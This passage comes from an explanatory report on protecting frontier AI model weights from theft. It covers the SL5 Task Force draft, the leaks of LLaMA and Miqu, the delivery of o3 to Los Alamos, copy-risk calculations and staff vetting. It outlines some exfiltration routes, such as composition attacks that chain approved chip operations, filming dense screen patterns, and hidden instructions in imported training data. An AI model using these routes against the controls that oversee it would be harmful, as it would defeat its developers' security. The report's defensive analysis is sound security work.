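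Current products don't meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host's processor, and that the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. The manufacturer may therefore not promise protection against a technician with the right equipment. SL5 chips would have to resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted, including in the parts that do the calculations.

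Checking signatures also doesn't stop an insider from combining approved operations to do something that nobody approved, which the draft calls a composition attack. For example, one operation might copy some weights into working memory, a second might rearrange them, and a third might return the contents of that memory as an ordinary result. Each is useful in normal work, so testers who examine them separately could approve all three.

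The draft offers two possible solutions. A chip could check that operations run in an approved order, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Or engineers could fuse the operations into larger programs and check each program as a whole. Fused programs do not require a chip manufacturer's help, but they are harder to write and change.

Waiting for better chips is risky because manufacturers have to add these features before they finalise a design for production. A company that wants suitable chips in 2028 has to persuade its suppliers years earlier. *AI Security Priorities*, which reflects the views of industry leaders, officials and other experts, ranks confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among its most important priorities. But better chips would make security depend more on the manufacturer's staff, because an insider who can alter a chip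 during production could bypass all the protections added later.

### What isolation costs researchers

Of all the restrictions, researchers may notice the ban on interactive coding most. They normally run a few lines, look at the result and decide what to try next. A program that needs 15 corrections might take an afternoon this way. The draft doesn't estimate how long testing and signing would take, but if each correction had to wait four hours, the same work would take 60 working hours. Researchers could fix many errors on smaller models first, but faults that appear only on the full model would become very slow to find.

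RAND's benchmark for SL3 lets some engineers work freely with the weights in an isolated room. The SL5 draft prohibits this inside a Weight Enclave. The rule prevents an insider from writing a quick script that prints the weights on a screen, but it also removes the place where engineers could investigate unexpected problems.

Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and no network may directly connect one enclave to another. This restricts training, because chips that train a model together must repeatedly combine their proposed updates to the weights. A full set of updates is roughly as large as the model, so a link slow enough to protect the weights would also take years to carry one set. One site's supply of chips and electricity would therefore limit the size of the largest training run.

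A company could carry the corrections between sites on encrypted drives. The draft's one example, which the authors call speculative, is a daily exchange during reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving scores for its attempts. Sites that normally combined corrections every minute would go from 1,440 exchanges a day to one. It is unclear whether a frontier model would still learn well with so few exchanges. Every drive that leaves an enclave also gives an insider another chance to steal weights.

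Thiergart said in 2025 that frontier engineers did not want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. The draft avoids this problem by allowing Red Zone offices in cities, but those offices depend on long encrypted links that a state would try hard to break into.

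### What the authors have not settled

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether any long-distance connection can be secure against their assumed attacker, even with several encryption devices in series. They raise this question about links between enclaves, which might allow training across several sites if they could be secured. The same doubt applies to links to city offices, although an attacker who broke into one would get code and results rather than the full weights.

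An air-gapped company still has to bring in training data, software and scientific papers, any of which could contain hidden instructions or faults. Under the draft, this material stays in a separate staging area until automated tools have screened it, and people review what the tools flag. But the draft acknowledges that current methods cannot reliably detect such attacks by a sophisticated opponent. An outsider might therefore influence a model through this material without stealing an employee's password.

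The authors also ask whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without government help. They have not set the cap or decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A shared room would be cheaper, but technicians repairing less sensitive machines would then work near the weights.

Another open question is who certifies the buildings. A government official accredits a SCIF, but under the draft the company's chief security officer or a site security manager can approve a Red Zone. Both work for a company that may have spent billions on the site and wants to start using it. An outside inspector would make the approval more credible, even if the technical requirements stayed the same.

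### The argument over building for 2028 or 2029

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so. Companies would prepare the slowest parts in advance without accepting all the restrictions immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5 without such an effort.

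Buildings are the clearest reason to start early. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that secure data centres take years to build, while leading models improve within months. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a report on data-centre security, warned in TIME's *Exclusive Report* that companies could end up with dozens of "stranded assets" they cannot upgrade to the necessary level of security.

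Suppose that preparing a $10 billion site for SL5 during construction adds $1 billion, while replacing the site later would cost the full $10 billion. Preparing early is cheaper on average if the chance of needing SL5 is above 10 per cent. If a site built to version 0.1 has only an even chance of meeting the final standard, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. These figures are invented, and they leave out losses from a theft while the company rebuilds, which could be larger than either amount.

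Opponents can point out that the draft lacks a cap and suitable chips, so a company that builds now may build the wrong thing. Full-scale SL5 facilities would also cost tens of billions of dollars, Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He supports the effort but accepts that a company would put itself at a competitive disadvantage by investing heavily in security if its rivals did not. He proposes that the US government pay for much of the development and own the full-scale sites.

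According to Arnold, supporters of light regulation reply that companies already have strong reasons to protect their work. Nevo thinks those reasons are too weak, because a company bears only part of the harm if an enemy steals or alters its model. The Financial Times investigation, which placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, gives his view some support, though Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Free Press Journal, which covered the same report, noted that isolating networks and restricting employees' access could slow model development.

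SL5 also doesn't protect weights until the company uses it. If the company trains a model on an ordinary network and discovers only afterwards that it is dangerous, a spy may already have copied the weights by the time they are moved into an enclave. The company would therefore have to decide whether the model might need SL5 before training it, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do.

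RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower facility that only runs finished models. It uses data diodes, which physically limit data to traveling in one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND thinks developers could build it today with proven technology. But its fixed software and limited connections restrict its use, and RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Nevo likewise proposed starting with small facilities that run models but don't train them. This would test much of the hardware at a lower cost, but the developer would still have to protect the weights during training.

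The Task Force is developing mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. The group also plans to measure how productive researchers are behind an air gap. Competition becomes a much weaker reason to delay if researchers lose only a few per cent of their output, but if they lose half, few companies are likely to put SL5 into operation voluntarily, even with the buildings ready.

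## Moving weights between zones: LLaMA, Miqu and the delivery to Los Alamos

An enclave protects only the copies inside it. Developers also give copies of their weights to researchers, customers and governments, and each recipient has to guard the file as carefully as the developer does. In two of three publicly reported handovers, those of LLaMA and Miqu, the model ended up free to download. In the third, OpenAI reportedly sent its weights to Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, in locked briefcases.

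### Why information may move up but not down

Classified computing has had a rule for such transfers since 1973, when David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a mathematical model of secrecy for the US Air Force. The Bell–LaPadula model gives every user and every file a level, such as secret or top secret. If L(u) is the level at which a user is working and L(f) is the level of a file, the two main rules are:

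- the user may read the file only if L(u) ≥ L(f)
- the user may write to the file only if L(f) ≥ L(u).

The first rule stops someone with a secret clearance from opening a top-secret report. The second stops someone working with top-secret reports from saving their contents in a secret file, where people with lower clearances could read them. The second rule also applies to programs, so malicious software running under an analyst's account cannot copy what she reads into a less protected folder. Information can therefore move up to a stricter level but not down. Chelsea Manning's workstation did not enforce this, so she could write secret files onto an ordinary disc.

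A company that applied the second rule strictly to weights could not sell access to its model, because the model computes every answer from the weights and the answers go to customers who aren't allowed to read them. Bell and LaPadula allowed for such cases by exempting "trusted" programs, which have been checked and found safe to write to a lower level. An interface that returns text but never weights has to be trusted in this sense.

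Organisations also move information between security levels in other ways. A one-way link has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so a secure network can take in files but has no electrical path for sending them out. At an inspected transfer point, software or a person checks each outgoing file's type, size and label. This works for a page of test scores, but an inspector cannot tell what an encrypted file contains. In formal downgrading, an authorised official lowers the information's level, either because it no longer needs the protection or after removing the sensitive parts. A developer that publishes an old model's weights downgrades them irreversibly.

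The security level applies to the information rather than the file, so backups, compressed copies and copies at other organisations all need the same protection as the original. US agencies can rely on each other's SCIFs, but AI companies have no common inspector and often have to take a partner's word that its security is adequate.

### LLaMA: approved researchers and a public leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. CyberScoop reported that Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. Eligible applicants included academics, government officials and members of civil society, who applied through an online form. Meta's licence allowed only non-commercial research. Each approved applicant received a copy of the weights, so the model's security depended on university computers and personal accounts that Meta did not control.

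The arrangement lasted about a week. On 3 March someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People downloading a torrent also share pieces of it with each other, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Someone also asked Meta, on the model's GitHub page, to add the torrent link to the official instructions.

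The leaker may have been traceable. Analytics India Magazine claimed the files still contained a unique identifier that could reveal who had received them. This claim is unconfirmed. The magazine also said Meta had taken no visible action after several days. When Vice asked about the leak, Meta did not deny it and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

After the leak, Meta's rules mostly affected people who were willing to follow them. *Runaway LLaMA* noted that a Stanford team held back the weights of Alpaca, a model it had built from LLaMA, while it discussed the matter with Meta. Anyone willing to ignore the licence could use the leaked files. The article still argued that wide access to such models did more good than harm. Meta seems to have reached a similar view, since it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July.

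### Miqu: a customer's employee

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Decoder reported that Miqu beat the French company Mistral's strongest model in some tests, and beat every language model except GPT-4 in one.

In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked Miqu. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. He also said that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly", which suggests that the company had not guarded it closely. Nobody outside Mistral has confirmed his account, and some people had suspected Mistral itself of leaking the model.

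The leaked copy was compressed and watermarked. Miqu's 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each but only 35 at four bits each, small enough for a cheap memory stick. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used the watermark to identify the customer. Removing the files from Hugging Face would not have undone the leak, because every downloaded copy would have remained.

Users of the site disagreed about whether the leak was serious. In a discussion on the model's page, *Might consider attribution*, one called it a publicity win for Mistral, and another called Miqu a stolen model and accused its defenders of discouraging companies from sharing their work. The test results matter more for security, because they showed that Miqu, which Mistral considered old, could still compete with the company's best product. Its age alone was therefore a poor reason to protect it less.

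### o3: briefcases and a closed network

The delivery to Los Alamos went in the opposite direction, from a company to a more secure zone. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists from the other two main American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, would share it.

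Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026) reports that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model. The reporter visited eight months after the delivery, so he evidently relied on someone else's description of it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August 2025 that Venado was running o3 on a classified network, and OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) also confirmed the installation. Neither organisation described how the weights travelled or who was responsible for them afterwards.

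It is also unclear whether Venado was already on the classified network when the briefcases arrived. On 8 May, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) described the move to that network as under way. The laboratory said in an August announcement that the computer had moved "earlier this year", while Vox dates the move to August. If Vox is right, the weights spent about three months on a less restricted network.

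Los Alamos is a much safer place for a copy of model weights than a researcher's laptop. It has guards, cleared staff and computers with no connection to the wider internet. If weights went missing, investigators would have a limited number of people to question. But *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that closed classified networks are not immune to cyberattack and that the laboratories' ordinary research networks are more exposed.

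OpenAI gave up some control in exchange. It can suspend a customer's account remotely, but it cannot switch off a model on a closed network. The model's usage records may contain secrets about nuclear weapons, so under the Bell–LaPadula rules they cannot flow back to the company without an official review. The January agreement did provide for some oversight by OpenAI researchers with security clearances, who would review selected uses of the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

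OpenAI kept more control when it agreed in 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*, it said it would deploy them only through the cloud, run its own safety systems and keep cleared employees involved. The weights still have to be on a machine that the classified network can reach, so these terms affect who manages the copy more than how many copies there are.

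The three nuclear laboratories have also had to agree on rules for moving weights among themselves. In a pilot project, each trained a shared model on its own restricted data, and they regularly exchanged and averaged the updated weights. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* reports that they put their data management and weight-transfer procedures into a single memorandum. The training data was the main secret, and the laboratories exchanged weights to avoid moving it. But models can memorise parts of their training data, so weights trained on secret data should stay at the same security level as that data.

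### What one more copy costs

Suppose the weights have a 1 per cent chance of being stolen from the developer's own site in a given year, and a 10 per cent chance of being stolen from a partner that holds a copy. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both copies stay safe is 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1 per cent, so the chance that at least one is stolen is 10.9 per cent.

If the developer spent heavily to halve the risk at its own site, the total would fall only to about 10.5 per cent. Removing the partner's copy would cut the total to 1 per cent. Over five years, the chance of a loss is about 44 per cent with the partner's copy and 5 per cent without it.

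The table repeats the calculation for a developer that adds one copy at a time. The individual risks are invented.

| Copy added | Its own yearly risk | Yearly chance that a thief gets at least one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Main store | 1% | 1.0% |
| Second cloud host | 2% | 3.0% |
| Backup | 1% | 4.0% |
| Compressed version on a research server | 3% | 6.8% |
| One researcher's laptop | 5% | 11.5% |
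| Partner's site | 10% | 20.3% |

Some copies are harder to give up than others. A second cloud host may be necessary to serve customers. A backup protects against fire and accidental deletion, and the developer can make it much less useful to a thief by encrypting it and storing the key elsewhere. If the backup and its key each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, a thief would get both in the same year once in 10,000 years on average. But an administrator who restores backups may have access to both, so the developer should divide that job between two people.

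The copy on a researcher's laptop is the easiest to remove, because the researcher can usually reach the same model through an interface. Engineers also make compressed versions to run a model more cheaply, and Miqu leaked in this form. A security team will miss these versions if it searches only for files of the original size.

The copies are not independent, since one software flaw or one dishonest administrator can expose several of them. This hardly affects the combined risk for the developer and its partner, which must lie between 10 and 11 per cent however their risks are related. It matters much more when there are many similar copies. Ten laptops with a 5 per cent risk each have a combined risk of about 40 per cent if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent if they are not.

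CSIS argues that as laboratories become harder to break into, attackers have more reason to target their partners. If the developer in the example halved its own risk to 0.5 per cent, but this pushed attackers towards the partner and raised the partner's risk to 10.5 per cent, the total risk would still be 10.9 per cent despite the developer's spending on security.

A partner can increase the risk even when it never holds the weights. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which he thought made a leak almost inevitable. Anthropic could at least close the route used by the unauthorised group described earlier, but that would not have helped if a vendor had leaked the weight file.

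### Watermarks, encryption and custody records

A developer can watermark weights by making small changes that barely affect the model's answers. If each recipient gets a different pattern, the developer can tell whose copy leaked. This may deter a customer's employee who expects the developer to find the file. It doesn't help against a foreign state or a rival that keeps the model private, because the developer never sees the copy.

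Even a clear watermark shows only which recipient's copy leaked. If 30 people at a customer could open the file, or a hacker stole it from the customer, investigators still have to find out who took it. Two recipients can also compare their copies, find where the watermarks differ and scramble those parts, and further training may weaken the mark.

Encryption in transit makes weights from a stolen briefcase or an intercepted download useless to anyone without the key. That protection ends when the recipient runs the model, unless the recipient's chips support the confidential computing described earlier. If Mistral's account is correct, encryption would not have prevented the Miqu leak, because the customer was supposed to be able to use the file. Nor would it have prevented the LLaMA leak if an approved researcher was responsible, which seems likely.

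Custody records list who held each copy, where and when. They can confirm that every drive arrived and, with a cryptographic checksum, that nobody altered the files on the way. They give investigators a short list of suspects. But a complete record does not prove that nobody copied a drive between recorded handovers, and a certificate that the recipient has deleted the weights covers only the copies the recipient admits to having.

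Physical delivery also needs its own controls because it bypasses any limit on outgoing network traffic. A courier who delivers two terabytes in six hours averages about 740 megabits per second, far above any of the caps discussed earlier. A company that sends out drives should have two people approve each shipment, count the drives and check that they contain only what the recipient needs.

### Bringing the evaluator to the weights

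A developer can avoid sending out a copy of the weights by bringing the person to them. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, from Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, proposed this for outside auditors, citing the LLaMA and Miqu leaks. They expected companies to respond to leaks by limiting auditors to sending the model questions and reading its answers. That protects the weights, but they argued that it makes audits shallow. Auditors who see only answers can easily miss inputs that make a model misbehave. Studying a model's inner workings is almost impossible without gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would alter its output.

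Volkov and colleagues suggested two ways to give auditors deeper access. One is to let them work freely with the weights inside a SCIF, where they surrender their phones at the door and cannot carry out paper or storage devices. The other is to give them a laptop that has no working ports and can only connect to the company's research system. The company could watch for unusual activity on the laptop and lock it remotely.

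They called the article an opinion piece and left the costs for later work, including whether a SCIF would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20 per cent or by a factor of ten. They thought rooms in universities and AI hubs could be cheap enough and would give academics access to frontier models. But if such a room has its own computers, the developer has to send it a copy of the model, which brings back the problem the room was meant to solve. If the room connects to the developer's computers instead, the developer has to secure a long-distance connection.

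If auditors can run their own code on the weights and use the laptop at home, they could steal the weights by filming the screen. A program could display the trillion numbers, far too many to type out by hand, as a series of dense patterns. At 100 kilobytes per pattern and ten patterns a second, filming a two-terabyte model compressed to 125 gigabytes would take about 35 hours. A ban on phones prevents this in a SCIF. Outside one, the research system has to keep raw weights off the screen.

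Auditors may not need to see raw weights, because the checked commands in RAND's SL3 benchmark could supply many of the gradients they want. These commands would not help with a method that nobody has built a command for, so a few auditors might still need a room where they can work with the weights directly.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can examine a model before its release and ask staff how a safeguard works, instead of relying on the company's published description. They might notice that someone has switched off a filter sooner than readers of a report would, but embedding them also increases the number of insiders.

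Evaluators probably add less risk than another copy of the weights would. If five evaluators each had a one in a thousand chance of stealing the weights in a year, the developer's total risk in the earlier example would rise from 1 to about 1.5 per cent. If each were ten times more likely to steal, it would rise to 5.9 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent with a partner's copy. Sending a partner the weights for only two weeks would keep the total to about 1.4 per cent, provided the partner then deleted them.

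Evaluators could also carry ideas from one company to another. Someone who spends six months at Anthropic and the next six at OpenAI may remember training techniques from the first company, and searching people as they leave wouldn't prevent this. The companies could assign different evaluators to each developer, or keep evaluators away from training methods they don't need for their tests. Both measures have a drawback, because experience at several companies helps an evaluator recognise when one of them is doing badly.

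The evaluators' findings also have to leave the secure zone, so someone must check their notes for secrets. If the company checks them alone, it could remove a damaging result and call it a trade secret. The company and the evaluators should agree in advance on what counts as secret and let a third party settle disputes.

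## The SL5 Task Force's scheme for vetting staff

Outside evaluators, administrators and custodians of the weights all need access that they could misuse, so a company has to decide whom to trust with it. Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning each position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access it gives to protected models and to the systems that secure them. The company would review each position every year and whenever its duties change.

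### What each level requires

Every employee, even at SenL-1, completes what the draft calls a "Private SF-86". The SF-86 is a US government form on which applicants for sensitive posts report their past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and criminal records. The private version is modelled on it but relies on sources a company can lawfully use.

| Level | Example of a holder | Vetting | Obligations | Monitoring |
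|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Recruiter with ordinary office access | Disclosure packet, with a recheck every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-2 | Engineer on a customer product | Disclosure packet | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Researcher who uses unpublished training code | Disclosure packet | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs | Closer than at SenL-2 |
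| SenL-4 | Engineer who maintains systems that run protected models | Packet, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Also gives notice of travel and accepts two-person approval | Closer than at SenL-3 |
| SenL-5 | Custodian of the weights | Packet and interviews, with a recheck every 13 months | Also follows custodian rules and accepts restrictions after leaving | Intensive monitoring of work in restricted systems |

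The draft describes positions only at the lowest and highest levels and leaves the details to a separate document, so the jobs shown for the middle three levels are illustrative.

Suppose a company hires an engineer to work on its billing software. She fills in the packet, signs a confidentiality agreement and starts with ordinary access. Two years later she joins a research team at SenL-3. The move triggers a new screening, and from then on she has to report foreign contacts.

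When an employee starts maintaining the systems that run the company's best model, at SenL-4, interviewers speak to her and to people who know her. The draft calls for verified interviews, which should be more thorough than the 2011 check on Edward Snowden that relied on his mother and girlfriend. If the company needs her to start before vetting is complete, it must add temporary controls.

A custodian at SenL-5 can enter a Red Zone without an escort and approve operations on the weights. Each operation needs two people, but only one has to be a custodian. Custodians also accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job. In California, where most frontier developers are based, these restrictions will mostly have to concern secrets, because state law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor.

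If a motive to steal arises at a random time between two checks, the next recheck comes on average nine months later at SenL-1 and six and a half months later at SenL-5. Under RAND's benchmark for SL3, companies screen staff with access to weights every six months. The SL5 draft assumes a much stronger attacker but has companies recheck custodians less than half as often. The draft's rechecks may well be more thorough, and warning signs from monitoring can trigger one early or lead the company to suspend someone's access.

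The disclosure packets are themselves a risk because they could be stolen. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A company that collects similar information from all its staff, including recruiters and receptionists, has a list of their debts and foreign relatives, which would help a spy choose whom to approach. Shorter forms at the lower levels would reduce this risk.

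### What a government clearance adds

A company can't apply for security clearances for its engineers on its own. According to RAND, a federal agency has to sponsor each applicant, and the applicant must need classified information for official duties. A commercial model's weights are not normally classified.

Like the Task Force's scheme, the government's system grades positions by the harm their holders could do. eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* sets three levels for national security positions. But government investigators can check an applicant's answers against police, immigration and intelligence records that a private employer cannot search. Lying on the SF-86 can also be a federal crime, whereas an applicant who lies to a private employer usually risks only losing the job.

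The next step, adjudication, is deciding whether a foreign relative or a large debt should disqualify the applicant. Government adjudicators apply common guidelines under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence, whose role is described in ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024). A company has to write its own guidelines and apply them to people it is eager to employ, and a manager who urgently needs a rare specialist is a poor judge of whether her debts matter.

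The government has also changed how it rechecks people. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets staff at defence contractors, and its *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended their periodic reinvestigations. The agency now relies on continuous vetting, which includes automated record checks, and on a new questionnaire every five years. That interval is much longer than the Task Force's 13 months, but the automated checks can reveal an arrest soon after it happens. DCSA still cannot always see whether an intelligence agency has already enrolled someone in continuous vetting, and when it can't, it asks for a new form. Missing information of this kind mattered in Snowden's case, when the NSA received no alert about the CIA's entry on him.

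State law also limits what an employer can do. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article by specialists in export controls, explains that a California employer who pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate's character must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it is about. The unsolved problems that Thiergart and colleagues list include monitoring in California and Illinois, and equivalent checks for foreign staff and overseas offices.

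### Two ways to vet custodians

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* offers two paths in a later wording of the screening control. The first is a formal partnership that would let the government investigate and adjudicate staff under its own rules. This would give the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. The second is the SenL scheme, which companies can adopt without the government, though it would work much better if the government shared information.

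The difference between company and government vetting matters most for an agent placed by a state. A state with $1 billion to spend could give an applicant a false career, including people to pose as former managers. A company that called all of them would hear a consistent story, but the government might have a visa application or an intelligence report that contradicts it.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) took a small step towards a partnership. It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and intelligence leaders 120 days, until about early October, to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, so officials could meet the deadline without offering that help. The memorandum must also be carried out within existing law and available funds, so it does not remove the legal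 obstacles in California.

Just Security suggests that the government could withhold sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override specific state procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. Withholding the information would keep an assessment out of a spy's hands, but an honest engineer could lose her job over a mistake that neither she nor her employer can see. She would need a way to appeal to an official who can read the file.

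Nevo proposes that two federal agencies, one of them DCSA, design screening for AI staff, with exceptions to employment law if necessary. He cites nuclear regulation as a precedent. Private reactor operators must submit a worker's fingerprints for an FBI check before giving that worker unescorted access, although most of these workers never see classified information.

Nevo also wants clear procedures for employees to tell the government about threats, and possibly special protection for the few who could undermine a system's security alone. These measures could help a coerced employee, whom screening treats only as a risk. An employee whose parents are threatened has a strong reason to hide it if reporting the threat would end her career.

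Companies may hesitate to give the government a say over whom they employ. In a filing for a planned stock market listing, which it confirmed in October 2026, Anthropic warned that its positions on AI policy could provoke "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* reports. Anthropic described this as a possible risk and did not say that any such action had begun. Still, a company in a dispute with the government has reason to want independent appeals before it lets officials decide who can work on its models.

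### The June order on foreign staff

On 12 June 2026, about a week after the presidential memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and barred its foreign employees from them. According to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries. The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

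The order governed use of the models, not who could guard the weights, but it renewed fears of a wider ban. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after the industry objected.

### The case for limits by nationality

A foreign government often has more power over its own citizens than over Americans. It can threaten relatives who live in the country, and China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence services. A thief with a home and a passport in another country may also escape prosecution, which weakens deterrence. Private screening is least reliable for people who have spent most of their lives abroad, because the employer has few records it can verify.

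A nationality rule is also quick to apply and doesn't require anyone to judge character. US export rules already work partly this way. They treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person in California as exporting it to that person's country.

How much a ban on foreign employees would help depends on how many people have access to the weights. Suppose 1,000 employees have access, 300 of them foreign. If one citizen in 1,000 would steal the weights and foreign employees were three times as likely to, the expected number of thieves would be 1.6. Barring every foreign employee would cut this to 0.7, a reduction of 56 per cent, but would exclude about 299 honest people. Limiting access to 100 people with the same mix of nationalities would cut it to 0.16, a reduction of 90 per cent.

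The threefold difference is invented, and a larger one would make the ban more effective. But even if no citizen would ever steal, a company could get much of the benefit by giving fewer people access. A nationality limit is therefore easiest to justify for the few jobs that still need access after those cuts, especially if the company cannot investigate the candidates properly.

### The case against

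The most common objection to a ban is the loss of talent. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading US AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A ban would affect fewer people than that, since many of them have become citizens and the export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons. But it could discourage researchers who have not yet moved to the United States. China is the main alternative destination and recruits actively, so a rule meant to keep knowledge from China could send skilled people there.

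A company that imposed a ban without a government order could also break the law. US employers generally may not reject people because of their national origin, or prefer citizens to permanent residents and refugees, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export-control checks discriminated against non-citizens. A government order could remove much of this legal risk, but it would not make the ban better at identifying thieves.

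Citizens also spy and leak. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira were all Americans. A US Defense Department study by Katherine Herbig, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), found that offenders since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign ties. This gives some support to checking foreign connections, but a ban on foreigners would not have excluded these offenders, because they were citizens. Because the study covered only Americans, it cannot show whether foreign employees are more dangerous than citizens.

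### Vetting people individually

Just Security recommends adapting technology control plans, which defence and semiconductor companies already use to decide who may see export-controlled technology. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watchlists. People who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons knowledge would also face questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern. The few who can move weights or disable safeguards would get the most thorough vetting, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.

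This is less intrusive than the Task Force's scheme for ordinary employees, because only those with the most sensitive access would complete a long questionnaire. It also distinguishes a Chinese researcher who left China as a child from an American whose business depends on a Chinese investor. But questions about contacts work best on people who answer honestly. A trained agent would leave out the contact that matters, and a private company might never find it.

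Individual vetting cannot remove nationality from the decision entirely, because the export rules still require licences for some work. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. For the most tightly controlled military information, the government's policy is to refuse applications for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore suggests excluding these employees from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, while letting them use the model for other work. It also calls on companies to log employees' prompts and the model's outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that no stored file contains.

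### What screening can predict

The polygraph, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while someone answers questions, is the best-studied tool for screening staff. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council concluded that it was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. The council found that polygraphs were more accurate, though still far from perfect, when examiners asked about a specific known event.

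The council illustrated the problem with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, so only one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. A more lenient test would fail only about 40 innocent people but miss eight of the ten spies. An agency could investigate everyone who failed, but it would mostly be investigating honest staff, and passing the test would be weak evidence of innocence.

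Federal law bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs, but on this evidence an AI company loses little by going without them. If it gave the stricter test to 50 custodians and one person in 1,000 was a spy, about eight honest custodians would fail, and the company would have only a 4 per cent chance of catching a spy.

Several well-known spies held clearances for years. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. No check at hiring could have found a motive that arose 23 years later. But he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a government salary, and investigators carefully reviewing his finances should have questioned that much sooner. Robert Hanssen began spying about three years after he joined the FBI, and the bureau never gave him a polygraph before his arrest in 2001.

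Ana Montes was closer to a placed agent. Cuba recruited her before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she later passed a polygraph. Her case is more worrying for the SenL scheme because its interviews rely on people's answers, and she had been prepared to deceive from the start.

These cases, like the nuclear failures that Bunn and Sagan collected, can't show how often vetting works, because would-be spies it deters from applying leave no record. Herbig found that two-thirds of American spies since 1990 had volunteered to spy, so changes in someone's finances and conduct after hiring matter at least as much as their background.

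## Monitoring staff: what detection experiments found

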